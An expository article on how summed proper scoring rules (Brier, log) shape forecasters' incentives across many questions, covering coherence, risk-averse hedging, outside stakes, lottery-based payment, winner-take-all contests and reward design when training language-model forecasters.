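# Cross-question incentives when one model is scored on many questions at once

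## How many answers are scored at once, and when the sum keeps each one honest

Forecasters rarely answer a single question. A meteorologist gives a chance of rain every morning, an entrant in a forecasting tournament puts probabilities on dozens of elections and interest-rate decisions, and a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) may state tens of thousands of probabilities during its training. Whoever runs the exercise usually scores each answer with a formula and adds up the scores. Because the forecaster is rewarded for the total, there may be cross-question incentives, where the best answer to one question depends on the others. Statisticians and economists have long studied how such formulas affect people, and AI developers now use the same formulas as training rewards.

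Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They ran 200 updates, each on a batch of 32 questions with eight sampled answers per question, and so scored about 51,000 answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, built a training set of about 52,000 questions from news articles. Both projects reward each answer separately and never show the model the sum of its rewards. But each update combines the effects of all the answers in a batch, so training as a whole pushes towards a higher sum.

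### Scoring one answer

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number, where higher is better. Here q is the stated probability and x is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is −(x − q)², the negative of the squared difference between the outcome and the stated probability. It is a common reward for forecasting models, and *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment built on live events, uses it. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't.

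An answer of 0.9 on an event that does not happen earns −0.81 under the Brier score and −2.30 under the log score. An answer of 1 on the same event earns −1, the worst possible Brier score, but minus infinity under the log score. Turtel and colleagues avoided infinite penalties by clipping every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, which makes the lowest possible log score about −6.9.

Now suppose the answerer believes the event has probability p. Its expected score from stating q is

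p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0),

where S(q, x) is the score. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture notes on eliciting beliefs, gives the standard definitions. A rule is proper if q = p maximises this expression for every p, and strictly proper if nothing else does. An honest report is a stated probability equal to the answerer's belief, so a strictly proper rule makes honesty the only best policy for someone who wants a high expected score.

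For the Brier score, the expression equals −p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The answerer can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives an example. With a belief of 0.6, the honest report has an expected Brier loss (the score without its minus sign) of 0.24, and reporting 0.65 raises the loss to 0.2425. Under the log score, the same exaggeration lowers the expected score from −0.673 to −0.678. Under both rules, a small misreport lowers the expected score only slightly, but every misreport lowers it.

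Many reasonable-looking formulas fail the test. If the grader uses the plain gap between q and x without squaring it, moving from an honest 0.6 to 0.65 cuts the expected loss from 0.48 to 0.47, and the best report is 1. Many other rules pass. Healy presents a result that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. The grader draws any strictly convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1, the answerer picks a tangent to it by naming q, and the grader pays the tangent's height at x, which is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome. The expected payment is the tangent's height at p. Every tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the answerer does best to pick the one that touches at p.

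### Adding the scores up

Take n questions with beliefs p₁ to pₙ and reports q₁ to qₙ. The total score is the sum of the scores on all of them. The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations whether or not the terms are independent, so

E[total] = Σᵢ [ pᵢ · S(qᵢ, 1) + (1 − pᵢ) · S(qᵢ, 0) ].

Each term in the expected total depends on one report and the corresponding belief. Changing q₃ therefore affects only the third term, which is highest at q₃ = p₃ because the rule is proper. The same holds for every question, so honest reports on all of them maximise the expected total, and if the rule is strictly proper, no other set of reports does. This remains true if the terms have fixed positive weights or if each question uses a different strictly proper rule. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) and *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) both contain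 versions of this result.

Correlation between the events does not change the expected total loss. Suppose the answerer gives each of two events a probability of 0.6. If the two always happen or fail together, the total Brier loss is 0.32 with probability 0.6 and 0.72 with probability 0.4, an average of 0.48. If they are independent, the loss is 0.32, 0.52 or 0.72, with probabilities 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, and the average is again 0.48. The variance is twice as large in the first case, but this gives the answerer a reason to adjust its answers only if it cares about the spread of the total.

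### Five conditions

The proof is short because it assumes a lot. A scheme is incentive compatible if honest reports maximise the answerer's reward, and a sum of strictly proper scores is incentive compatible under five conditions.

1. The answerer values the total linearly, so that an extra point is worth the same at any total. Aversion to risk breaks this, and so does a prize that goes only to the best total.
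2. It has no outside stake, meaning a gain or loss from an event apart from the score. A forecaster who owns shares in the company under discussion has one.
3. The questions and their weights are fixed in advance and depend on neither the answers nor the outcomes. This fails if the answerer can skip questions, or if the grader rescales the scores after seeing them.
4. No answer affects any scored outcome. Performative prediction breaks this: a published forecast of a bank run may help to start one.
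5. The answerer's beliefs are given, so that effort is not at issue. This fails if finding things out is costly and the answerer chooses where to bother.

When one of these conditions fails, the best answer to one question can depend on the answers to the other questions or on their outcomes. Some failures also weaken the incentive to answer honestly when only one question is scored.

Healy says "proper" implies "incentive compatible" only for a risk-neutral answerer who maximises expected money. According to *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016), proper rules typically don't produce accurate assessments from risk-averse people. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) adds that ordinary scoring rules also assume "state-independence", meaning a payment is worth the same to the answerer whichever way the event turns out. An outside stake in the event can easily break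 this assumption. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) show that a sum of separate scores keeps answers honest once the answerer has done the work, but can be far from the best way to motivate that effort.

Condition 3 looks like bookkeeping, but it is easy to violate by accident. Suppose a score counts with weight w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. For any strictly proper rule the best report is then no longer p but

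p·w₁ / (p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀).

With a belief of 0.6 and w₁ twice w₀, the best answer is 0.75. The weight can also depend on a different event. If the second question counts only when the first event happens, the best answer to the second question is the probability of the second event given the first. This is fine if the grader wanted that conditional probability, but misleading otherwise.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a tempting mistake of this type, which is to divide each forecaster's score by the sum of everybody's scores so that the shares add to one. Because the sum varies with the outcome, the division reweights the outcomes, and forecasters gain by leaning towards the less likely ones. Subtracting an amount that depends only on the outcome and on other people's reports is safe, because it shifts a forecaster's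 score without changing which report is best.

### What an incentive is for a trained model

A paid forecaster can work out from the rules which answers will earn the most money, but a model in training need not reason about its rewards at all. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples answers, scores them, and adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes this as a selection process in which computations inside the model gain influence if they lead to rewarded behaviour. On this view, a wish for reward is only one of several motives that could produce that behaviour. Another essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the stronger claim that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value reward primarily and for its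 own sake. Most of the theory of scoring rules doesn't depend on whether models come to value reward. A scheme gives a model an incentive to shade its answers if shading raises the expected reward, because training then favours shading whether or not the model reasons about it.

In practice, the incentive therefore depends on the quantity the update uses, which may differ from the stated score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular training method, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does no harm, but dividing by the standard deviation breaks condition 3 because the spread of the rewards depends on which outcome occurred.

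Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, measured the effect with the log score as the reward. In a toy problem with 20 categories of question and known true probabilities, GRPO pushed answers to the lowest available value when the true probability was below 0.5 and to the highest when it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy, the share of predictions on the right side of 0.5, hardly differed (67% with the division, 68% without), so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

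A rough calculation shows why the answers move to the extremes. Suppose the sampled answers lie close together, and take one that is a standard deviation above the group's average. Its standardised reward is about +1 if the event happens and about −1 if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected reward is about p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p exceeds one half, however high the answers already are. A proper rule is proper because its steepness differs between the two outcomes, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes that difference. The standardised reward then behaves like the plain-gap formula, whose best report for any belief above one half is 1. The calculation holds for any smooth proper rule, so switching from the log score to the Brier score should not help.

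Leaving out the division solves this problem, and Turtel and colleagues left it out for this reason. They also dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because it trades forecast quality against closeness to that model. Even with these changes, the theory only identifies the best policy, and a finite training run may not reach it. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasters with five strictly proper rules, all with the same honest optimum. The resulting Brier losses on new questions ranged from 0.165 to 0.173, and calibration differed more.

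### Questions that are logically related

The proof assumes that the beliefs in a set are consistent with one another, but they may not be. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns 60% to each of the two main parties winning the US presidential election. If exactly one of them must win, the Brier loss is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 on the winner's question and 0.6² = 0.36 on the loser's, for a total of 0.52 whichever party wins. Answering 0.5 to both questions would give a loss of 0.25 on each, or 0.50 in total, so the forecaster's loss is 0.02 higher in either case.

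The two answers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a square. The possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the pairs that add to one form the line segment between them. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual outcome. The nearest point to (0.6, 0.6) on the segment is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras, moving there reduces the squared distance to either corner by 0.02.

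A set of answers is coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. Bruno de Finetti first studied the penalty for incoherent answers, using squared gaps between answers and outcomes. Predd and colleagues proved the general theorem for a finite list of events and any continuous strictly proper rule, with the scores summed. For every incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a better total in every possible outcome, and no other set does at least as well as a coherent set in every outcome. Later work relaxes these assumptions. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) covers totals that are not sums, and *Dominating countably many forecasts*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014), studies infinite lists.

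The guarantee covers only the total over the related questions, so single answers can get worse. In the election example, moving from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the loss on the winner's question from 0.16 to 0.25. This may be part of why Paleka and colleagues' repair tool, which adjusts a model's forecast until it agrees with the model's answers to related questions, failed to make the forecasts more accurate. Someone who is certain of a single absurd future is also perfectly coherent, so coherence is not the same as good judgement, a point Andrews (2026) insists on in *Revealed Rationality*.

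An answerer with a reason to be coherent may still be incoherent. If it sincerely holds 0.6 for each party and takes the questions one at a time, it will see nothing wrong with either answer. Current language models are often in this position. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked fifteen of them about the next day's return on a stock, using 14 logically related events and a separate session for each question. They measured incoherence as the profit that a bettor could guarantee, per unit staked, by betting against the stated probabilities (0.10 in the election example). Incoherence ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while average Brier losses stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, questions that tied two stocks or several days together increased its incoherence. Putting all 14 questions into one query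 reduced it almost to zero.

So at least one model can give coherent answers when it sees the related questions together. It is less clear whether separate rewards teach it to do so when it sees only one. Andrews and Sarkar suspect that rewards for single examples don't necessarily encourage a model to think through related events. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, makes a sharper argument about ordinary language-model training, which applies the log score to each next word. If a corpus comes from two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles, the best-scoring model matches the author that the style suggests. It may therefore give the claim a probability of 0.6 when a user asks in one style and 0.4 in the other. Each answer is right as a prediction of the text, and no term in the sum compares the two.

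However, Chandak and colleagues rewarded each question separately and still found that their model's long-range forecasts became more consistent, by 44% on a measure based on guaranteed betting profits and by 19% on a statistical one. This would be expected if the forecasts simply moved closer to the true probabilities, which are always consistent with one another. Separate scoring seems to make forecasts more consistent only to the extent that it makes them more accurate.

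### What separate probabilities leave out

Even honest and coherent answers don't show how events are correlated. If two events each have probability 0.5, they may be independent, always occur together, or never occur together. The honest reports and the expected total are the same in all three cases. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* makes the general point that a sum of this kind can identify each event's probability but not the correlations between events.

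The amount of missing information grows quickly with the number of events, because a full joint distribution over n yes-or-no events takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 3 for two events and more than a million for twenty. A grader who cares about a particular combination, such as two power stations failing on the same day, can add it as a question and score it like the rest. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) points out that if the list contains two perfectly correlated versions of one event, that event counts twice towards a forecaster's measured accuracy. This can change which forecaster scores highest, though it gives no one a reason to lie.

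## Hedging when the total is not valued linearly

Condition 1, that an extra point is worth the same at any total, often fails in practice. A forecaster who would lose a contract after one very bad year gains more from avoiding a very low total than from improving a good one. Economists describe this with a utility function U, which gives the value the answerer places on each possible total, and they assume that the answerer maximises expected utility. Condition 1 holds when U is a straight line. If U flattens as the total rises, the answerer is risk-averse, and correlation between questions then matters.

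An answerer has utility U(T) = −exp(−T), where T is its total score, so an extra point is worth e (about 2.7) times as much when the total is one point lower. The answerer receives Brier scores and believes that an event has probability 0.8.

### Questions that share an outcome

Suppose m questions all resolve the same way, as five rewordings of one question would. Expected utility is concave and treats the reports alike, so the best policy gives every question the same report r. The total is −m(1 − r)² if the event happens and −m·r² if it doesn't, which makes expected utility

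−[0.8 · exp(m(1 − r)²) + 0.2 · exp(m·r²)].

At the best r the derivative is zero, so

0.8 · (1 − r) · exp(m(1 − r)²) = 0.2 · r · exp(m·r²).

Taking logarithms and using r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1 gives

logit(r) = logit(0.8) − m(2r − 1),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The solution is about 0.72 for one question, 0.60 for five and 0.56 for ten.

The same distortion appears when a grader weights the two outcomes differently, but here the weights come from the answerer's own preferences. A point is worth more in the outcome with the lower total. For any report above one half, that is the outcome where the event does not happen, so the answerer gives that outcome extra weight and reports a lower probability. The term m(2r − 1) is the gap between the two totals, and it grows with every further question on the same outcome.

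With five such questions, honest reports give a total of −0.2 with probability 0.8 and −3.2 with probability 0.2. Reports of 0.6 give −0.8 or −1.8 with the same probabilities. This lowers the expected total by 0.2 points but narrows the gap between the outcomes from 3 points to 1. The answerer would value the honest reports the same as a certain total of −1.77, and the reports of 0.6 the same as a certain −1.10. Shading an answer in this way, so that its score offsets a loss elsewhere, is called hedging.

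### Independent questions

The quantity exp(−T) is a product with one factor per question. If the outcomes are independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations, and expected utility is

−E[exp((x₁ − q₁)²)] · E[exp((x₂ − q₂)²)] · …

Each factor is positive and contains a single report, so the answerer does best by making each factor as small as possible separately. This is the one-question problem, so the best report stays at 0.72 however many independent questions there are. The answerer still shades each answer to reduce the risk on that question, but no answer depends on another.

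Suppose the answerer assigns probability 0.8 to each of two events. Its best report for each is 0.67 when the events always coincide, 0.72 when they are independent, and 0.74 when at most one can fail to occur. It shades least in the last case because a bad score on one question guarantees a good score on the other.

Hedging depends on the correlation between scores, not between events. For example, an event and its opposite are perfectly negatively correlated, but honest answers of 0.8 and 0.2 always earn identical scores, so the pair counts as two questions on one outcome.

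### Other utility functions and scoring rules

For a single question, risk aversion pulls reports towards one half under a wide range of utility functions. Armantier and Treich (2010) proved this in *Eliciting Beliefs* for every proper rule that pays the same in both outcomes when the report is one half, which includes the Brier and log scores. They also proved that more risk-averse answerers report closer to one half. With the log score and the exponential utility used here, m questions on one outcome give logit(r) = logit(0.8)/(m + 1), so the best report is 0.67 for one question and 0.56 for five.

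Whether the distortion grows with the number of questions depends on how the answerer's relative risk aversion (roughly, reluctance to gamble a given share of one's income) changes with income. An answerer that gives the same report to m questions on one outcome receives the same total as it would from one question with its score multiplied by m, so Armantier and Treich's theorem about larger payments applies. Larger payments push reports towards one half if relative risk aversion rises with income, push them back towards the belief if it falls, and have no effect if it is constant.

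Square-root utility is an example of the constant case. If the grader adds one point to each Brier score to keep scores positive, an answerer with this utility and a belief of 0.8 reports 0.74, whether it faces one question or ten with the same outcome. On many independent questions, it reports close to its true belief because each score is small compared with the total. Exponential utility is unusual because it makes the answerer equally averse to a given gamble at every total, so its best report on one question doesn't depend on the other questions when they are independent.

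A convex U, which gets steeper as the total rises, reverses the direction. With U(T) = exp(T), the sign of the last term changes:

logit(r) = logit(0.8) + m(2r − 1).

The best report is now about 0.90 for one question and 0.998 for five questions that depend on the same outcome. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* credits Winkler and Murphy with showing in 1970, for some specific utility functions, that risk-seeking people report very sharp distributions. Prizes for the best total can produce similar behaviour in people who are not risk-seeking.

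### Outside stakes

Now suppose the answerer also gains Δ points if the event happens, whatever it reports. The same derivation gives

logit(r) = logit(0.8) − m(2r − 1) − Δ.

With one question, if the answerer also gains 1 when the event happens, its best report falls from 0.72 to 0.56, because it uses the score to insure against the event not happening. Armantier and Treich point out that a stake in the event can also reduce the distortion. If the answerer loses 0.6 when the event happens, its best report is exactly its honest answer of 0.8, because that answer leaves it equally well off in both outcomes.

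An answerer that values the total linearly gains nothing from this hedge. The stake adds 0.8Δ to its expected total whatever it reports, so honesty remains best. Condition 2 is therefore stricter than necessary when condition 1 holds. A fixed stake distorts answers only when the answerer values the total nonlinearly, but a stake that the answer can influence can distort answers even when the valuation is linear.

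For any one question, the other questions in the set are also a stake. Four other questions on the same outcome, each answered r, score 4(2r − 1) points more in total if the event happens than if it doesn't. Substituting this amount for Δ in the one-question formula gives the five-question formula. The effect is larger when the answerer can no longer change its earlier answers. Suppose it considers an event 80% likely and has already reported 0.8 on four questions about it. Those answers score 2.4 points more in total if the event happens than if it doesn't, so its best answer to the fifth question is 0.34.

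If the answerer can choose the size of its stake, its report may contain no information about its belief. For example, if it can bet any amount on the event at even odds and its belief is 0.8, it does best to bet 0.69 points and report 0.5. With a belief of 0.9, it does best to bet 1.10 points and again report 0.5. It uses the bet to act on its belief and the score to even out the two outcomes. Armantier and Treich prove more generally that when a winning bet returns a profit of k per unit, a risk-averse answerer's best report is 1/(1 + k), the probability implied by the betting odds, across a range of beliefs. People in their experiment hedged in roughly this way, but less completely.

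### Why small payments are not enough

A common response to risk aversion is to keep the payments small, one of two remedies that Healy traces to Savage. Over a short enough range, any smooth curve is nearly straight. If the grader multiplies every score by a, the formula becomes

logit(r) = logit(0.8) − a·m(2r − 1) − Δ.

As a shrinks to zero, the middle term disappears. The best report then returns to 0.8 if there is no stake, but approaches 0.60 with a stake of 1, and reducing the payments further will not bring it closer to the belief.

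De Finetti argued that graders could ignore curved utility as long as payments were small, an assumption he called the "hypothesis of rigidity". In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, Kadane and Winkler (1987) found this assumption insufficient once they considered the expert's wealth apart from those payments. Their "extended hypothesis of rigidity" adds that this other wealth must be independent of the events being predicted.

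The reason for requiring independence is easiest to see when payments are tiny. The value of one more point, U′(W), then depends only on the rest of the expert's wealth, W. The best report weights the probability of each outcome by the average of U′(W) given that outcome. If W is independent of the event, the two averages are equal and cancel. The expert's wealth can therefore be extremely uncertain without distorting the report, as long as that uncertainty is unrelated to the question.

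Kadane and Winkler's longer analysis, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), compares scoring rules with two other ways of eliciting a probability, lotteries and promissory notes (the expert prices a note that pays out if the event happens). All three recover the belief when utility is linear. When utility is curved but there is no stake, lotteries still recover it exactly, while scoring rules and notes do so only in the limit of small payments. When utility is curved and there is a stake, all three can fail.

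The extra condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory. People who know a lot about an industry often work in it or own shares in it, and Armantier and Treich expect most payments for predictions to be tiny compared with such stakes. The grader usually can't observe these stakes, so it can't correct for them.

Small payments become less effective as the number of related questions grows, because the formula depends on the product a·m. A grader that pays the average of m scores sets a to 1/m, so a·m is always 1. If the questions share an outcome and there is no outside stake, the best report is then 0.72 for any m. Armantier and Treich add that when relative risk aversion falls with income, cutting payments can increase the distortion over some ranges, although payments close enough to zero still restore honesty if there is no outside stake.

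### Paying for one question at random

The grader can instead announce that it will draw one question at random and pay only the score on that question. Expected utility is then the average of the expected utilities from the separate questions:

(1/m) · Σᵢ E[U(S(qᵢ, xᵢ))].

When the grader draws one question and counts only its score, a good score on one question can't make up for a bad score on another. Each report then appears in only one term of the expected utility, even if the outcomes are correlated. With five questions on one outcome, this raises the best report from 0.60 to 0.72. The remaining gap to 0.8 comes from aversion to the risk within the drawn question.

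This result depends on the size of the payment. A grader that pays for one question out of five might multiply the score by five to keep the expected payment unchanged. The best report is then 0.60 again, since the answerer faces one question with a fivefold score. If the five questions are independent, this is worse than paying the plain sum, which gives 0.72, because drawing one question removes the averaging that would have reduced the answerer's risk.

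Random payment also relies on an assumption about how people treat the draw. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy showed in 2018 that statewise monotonicity is sufficient. This means, roughly, that someone who would prefer one set of answers to another whichever question the grader draws also prefers it before the draw. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this. Some people may instead treat the whole exercise as a single large gamble and distort its overall probabilities, in which case their answer to one question can still depend on their answers to the others.

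Evidence is mixed on whether people behave as the assumption requires. *Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) tested it with 1,003 online participants, whose decisions included three choices between gambles and one visual judgement. The test compared behaviour under random payment with behaviour when participants knew which decision would determine their pay. Random payment changed the distribution of choices in two of these four decisions, and the joint distribution in five of the six pairs of them.

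In one pair, standard theory predicts that a person will choose either the riskier option both times or the safer one both times. Under random payment, 59% did so, compared with 69% in an estimate that corrects for the distortion. These participants did not report probabilities, so the size of the effect may be different when people do. But the results for pairs are still a concern, because graders use random payment to keep one answer from affecting another.

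An outside stake still affects the answerer's report after the draw is introduced, because the answerer collects the stake whichever question the grader selects. With a stake of 1, the best report is 0.56. The grader can do better if it created the stake. For example, when people play a game and also predict their opponent's move, the grader can pay for either the game or the prediction, but not both, a method that Armantier and Treich credit to Blanco and colleagues.

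### Paying in chances of a prize

The second of Savage's remedies deals with risk aversion directly. If the only possible results are winning a fixed prize and not winning it, expected utility is

U(no prize) + P(win) · [U(prize) − U(no prize)].

The expected utility of a fixed prize rises linearly with the probability of winning it, whatever the shape of U. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) turns any suitable loss into such a probability. The grader draws a random number uniformly between 0 and some limit K, and pays the prize if the loss is below that number. If the loss never exceeds K, the chance of winning is 1 − loss/K, so the answerer maximises its chance of winning by minimising its expected loss. For five Brier-scored questions, the grader can use the total loss and set K to 5. The best report is then 0.8 on each question, whether or not the questions share an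 outcome. Some forecasting contests choose their winner by a lottery based on the same principle.

Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, give an example with a ball that may be red or white. A person who reports 0.3 for red gets a 51% chance of $50 if the ball is red and a 91% chance if it is white. If the person's belief is 0.3, the overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 51% + 0.7 × 91%, or 79%, and any other report lowers it. If the payment were in dollars instead of chances of winning, someone with the same belief and moderate risk aversion would report 0.34.

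The whole set of questions must share one prize. If each question has its own prize, the number of prizes becomes a new total, and a risk-averse answerer will hedge it. With five questions on one outcome and five separate one-point prizes, the best report under the exponential utility is 0.60, no better than under the plain sum. The loss must also have an upper limit, which the log score lacks unless the grader restricts how extreme a report can be.

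This method assumes that people combine their own uncertainty about the event with the stated chance of winning, as in the 79% calculation. Healy calls this "subjective-objective reduction" and proves that if every rescaled version of the quadratic rule rewards honesty, the person must be combining the two kinds of chance this way. Harrison and colleagues show that the person can still misjudge probabilities in some other ways. Someone who inflates or deflates the overall chance of winning still wants that chance to be as high as possible, so their best report stays the same.

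Healy also describes replacing the lottery score with a list of 100 choices. In each row, the person chooses between winning the prize if the event happens and winning it with a stated chance, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The grader picks one row at random and pays according to the choice made there. A false report gives the person the less attractive option in some rows, so honesty is best even for people who don't combine the two kinds of chance correctly.

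None of this removes the incentive to hedge an outside stake Δ. The prize adds U(Δ + prize) − U(Δ) if the event happens and U(prize) − U(0) if it doesn't. With the exponential function, the gain if the event happens is exp(−Δ) times the gain if it doesn't, whatever the size of the prize, and the best report satisfies logit(r) = logit(0.8) − Δ. A stake of 1 lowers the best report from 0.8 to 0.60, the same value as in the limit of small payments.

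| Payment for five questions on one outcome (belief 0.8) | Best report, no outside stake | Best report, gain of 1 if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five scores | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Score on one question drawn at random | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Score on one question drawn at random, times five | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| One prize, with a chance set by the total | 0.80 | 0.60 |

An October 2010 draft of the paper, Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, acknowledges this limitation, citing Karni and Safra's 1995 result that no scoring rule can recover the belief of someone with a stake in the outcome unless the grader knows that person's full utility function. If the grader controls the stake, it can pay the stake in chances of winning the prize too, and Armantier and Treich note that honesty is then best in theory.

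*Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When the Initial Endowment is Unobservable* (Jaffray and Karni, 1999) proposes two kinds of procedure for stakes that the grader can't see. One relies on utility having upper and lower bounds, and the other first infers the person's stake from other choices. Both require considerably more than a stated probability and a score.

### Training on expected reward

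Maximising the expected total means valuing it linearly, so training that does this does not favour hedging. If the training program draws one of m questions at random and multiplies its score by m, every policy's expected reward stays the same, and so does the expected update if updates are proportional to reward. The change only adds noise, raising the variance of the reward from 0.29 to 1.44 for five independent questions answered honestly at 0.8.

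Replacing a score with a random prize of the same expected value adds noise without changing the best answer. The model can again gain by hedging if the developer applies a nonlinear function to the total before using it as the reward, for example by capping high totals. Training then favours the reports that maximise the expected reward, and those reports depend on how the questions are correlated.

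## Contests in which only the best total wins

A contest with a single prize also applies a nonlinear function to the total. Only the highest total earns anything, so a contestant who wants the prize maximises the chance of winning, not the expected score. Most forecasting tournaments and machine-learning leaderboards rank entrants this way. Condition 1 therefore fails, even if each question has a strictly proper score.

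In these contests, the chance of winning replaces the utility function U. As a contestant's total rises, the chance of beating the best rival increases slowly at first, then steeply around the total that the best rival will probably reach, then slowly again. The curve bends upwards before the steep part, so a contestant who expects to trail gains from a more variable total, like the risk-seeking answerer with U(T) = exp(T). A contestant who expects to lead gains from a steadier total, because the curve flattens beyond the steep part. Contestants also have a reason to answer differently from their rivals, since they all face the same questions and nobody can pull ahead by giving the same answers.

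### One question, two forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with a single event. Ada believes its probability is 0.8, and Ben believes it is 0.9. If both answer honestly, Ben has the better score when the event happens and Ada has the better score when it doesn't, so Ada gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely. This raises her expected Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.1825, but that doesn't matter to her because only the best score wins.

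Ben now has a reason to report more than 0.95, and Ada then has a reason to report more than Ben. If each knows the other's belief and doesn't change their own, this stops only when both report 1 and a coin toss settles the tie. Dropping below 1 would then cut Ada's chance of winning from 50% to 20% and Ben's from 50% to 10%. Someone reading the two reports learns only that both forecasters think the event is more likely than not.

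Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, worked out the equilibrium for a less extreme case, in which each of two forecasters cares partly about their score and partly about beating the other. They found that a competitive forecaster typically does best by exaggerating probabilities towards 0 or 1, whether the other forecaster is honest or also competitive. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but a reader who knows how strongly they compete can correct for it. As a remedy, they propose a strictly proper joint scoring rule that makes the forecasters share business.

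Exaggeration may even help a reader who takes a simple average of the reports. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, under one model of public and private information, the average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. They reply that other ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average in practice and can use honest reports.

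When the answer is a quantity instead of a probability, contestants gain by giving different answers from one another, though not necessarily extreme ones. Suppose three forecasters know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three report the honest mean of 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them moves just below 0.5 while the others stay, that forecaster wins nearly half the time, but moving all the way to 0 wins only a quarter of the time. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) finds the same tendency in equilibrium, with winner-take-all contests making forecasts differ from one another too much.

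### Ten questions with a shared cause

Links between questions make exaggeration more effective. Suppose a hidden event has a 50% chance of happening, and ten questions each resolve yes with probability 0.9 if it happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. A contestant who can't tell whether it will happen should believe each question has a 0.5 chance of resolving yes. Answering 0.5 throughout gives a Brier loss of exactly 0.25 per question, or 2.5 in total. Answering 0.9 throughout loses 0.01 on each yes and 0.81 on each no, an average of 0.41 per question.

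Suppose the contestant who answers 0.9 faces nine honest rivals. If k questions resolve yes, the exaggerator's total loss is 8.1 − 0.8k, which is below each rival's 2.5 when k is at least 8. That happens 93% of the time if the hidden event occurs and almost never otherwise, so the exaggerator wins outright about 46% of the time. If all ten contestants were honest, each would win 10% of the time.

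Part of this advantage doesn't depend on the shared cause. Because the nine honest rivals give identical answers, changing one answer from 0.5 to 0.51 is enough to win half the time. This stops working once the rivals' totals differ by more than a tiny amount. The shared cause makes a large lead possible. When the hidden event happens, the exaggerator's loss averages 0.9, compared with 2.5 for the honest contestants. If the ten questions were independent, with even odds on each, answering 0.9 throughout would win outright only 5% of the time, because it would require at least eight yeses.

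An honest contestant does even worse if one rival answers every question 0.9 and another answers every question 0.1. The honest contestant then wins outright only when between four and six questions resolve yes, which happens 1.3% of the time, but still has the lowest expected loss of the three.

### Whether more questions restore honesty

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to the common belief that, in contests with many questions, skill outweighs luck and so strategic answers stop helping. In it, all the events are independent, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. One contestant knows each event's probability, and the others know nothing and honestly answer 0.5.

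Here the well-informed contestant gains by being too cautious. Honest answers beat answering 0.5 on every event only if more than 70% of the events turn out the way the contestant considers likely. Moving every answer halfway to 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.7 or from 0.1 to 0.3, lowers that threshold to 60%. The cautious answers therefore win whenever the honest ones would, and in some other cases. Monroe and colleagues prove that with 32 or more such events, the well-informed contestant still gains by being too cautious when all the contestants are only roughly honest, so no equilibrium keeps every contestant's answers close to their beliefs.

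However, the contestant gains less from this caution as the number of questions grows. It raises the chance of winning outright from 93% to 99% with ten questions, and from 99.92% to more than 99.999% with 32. The best answers stay far from the contestant's beliefs, but answering honestly would lose the contestant almost nothing.

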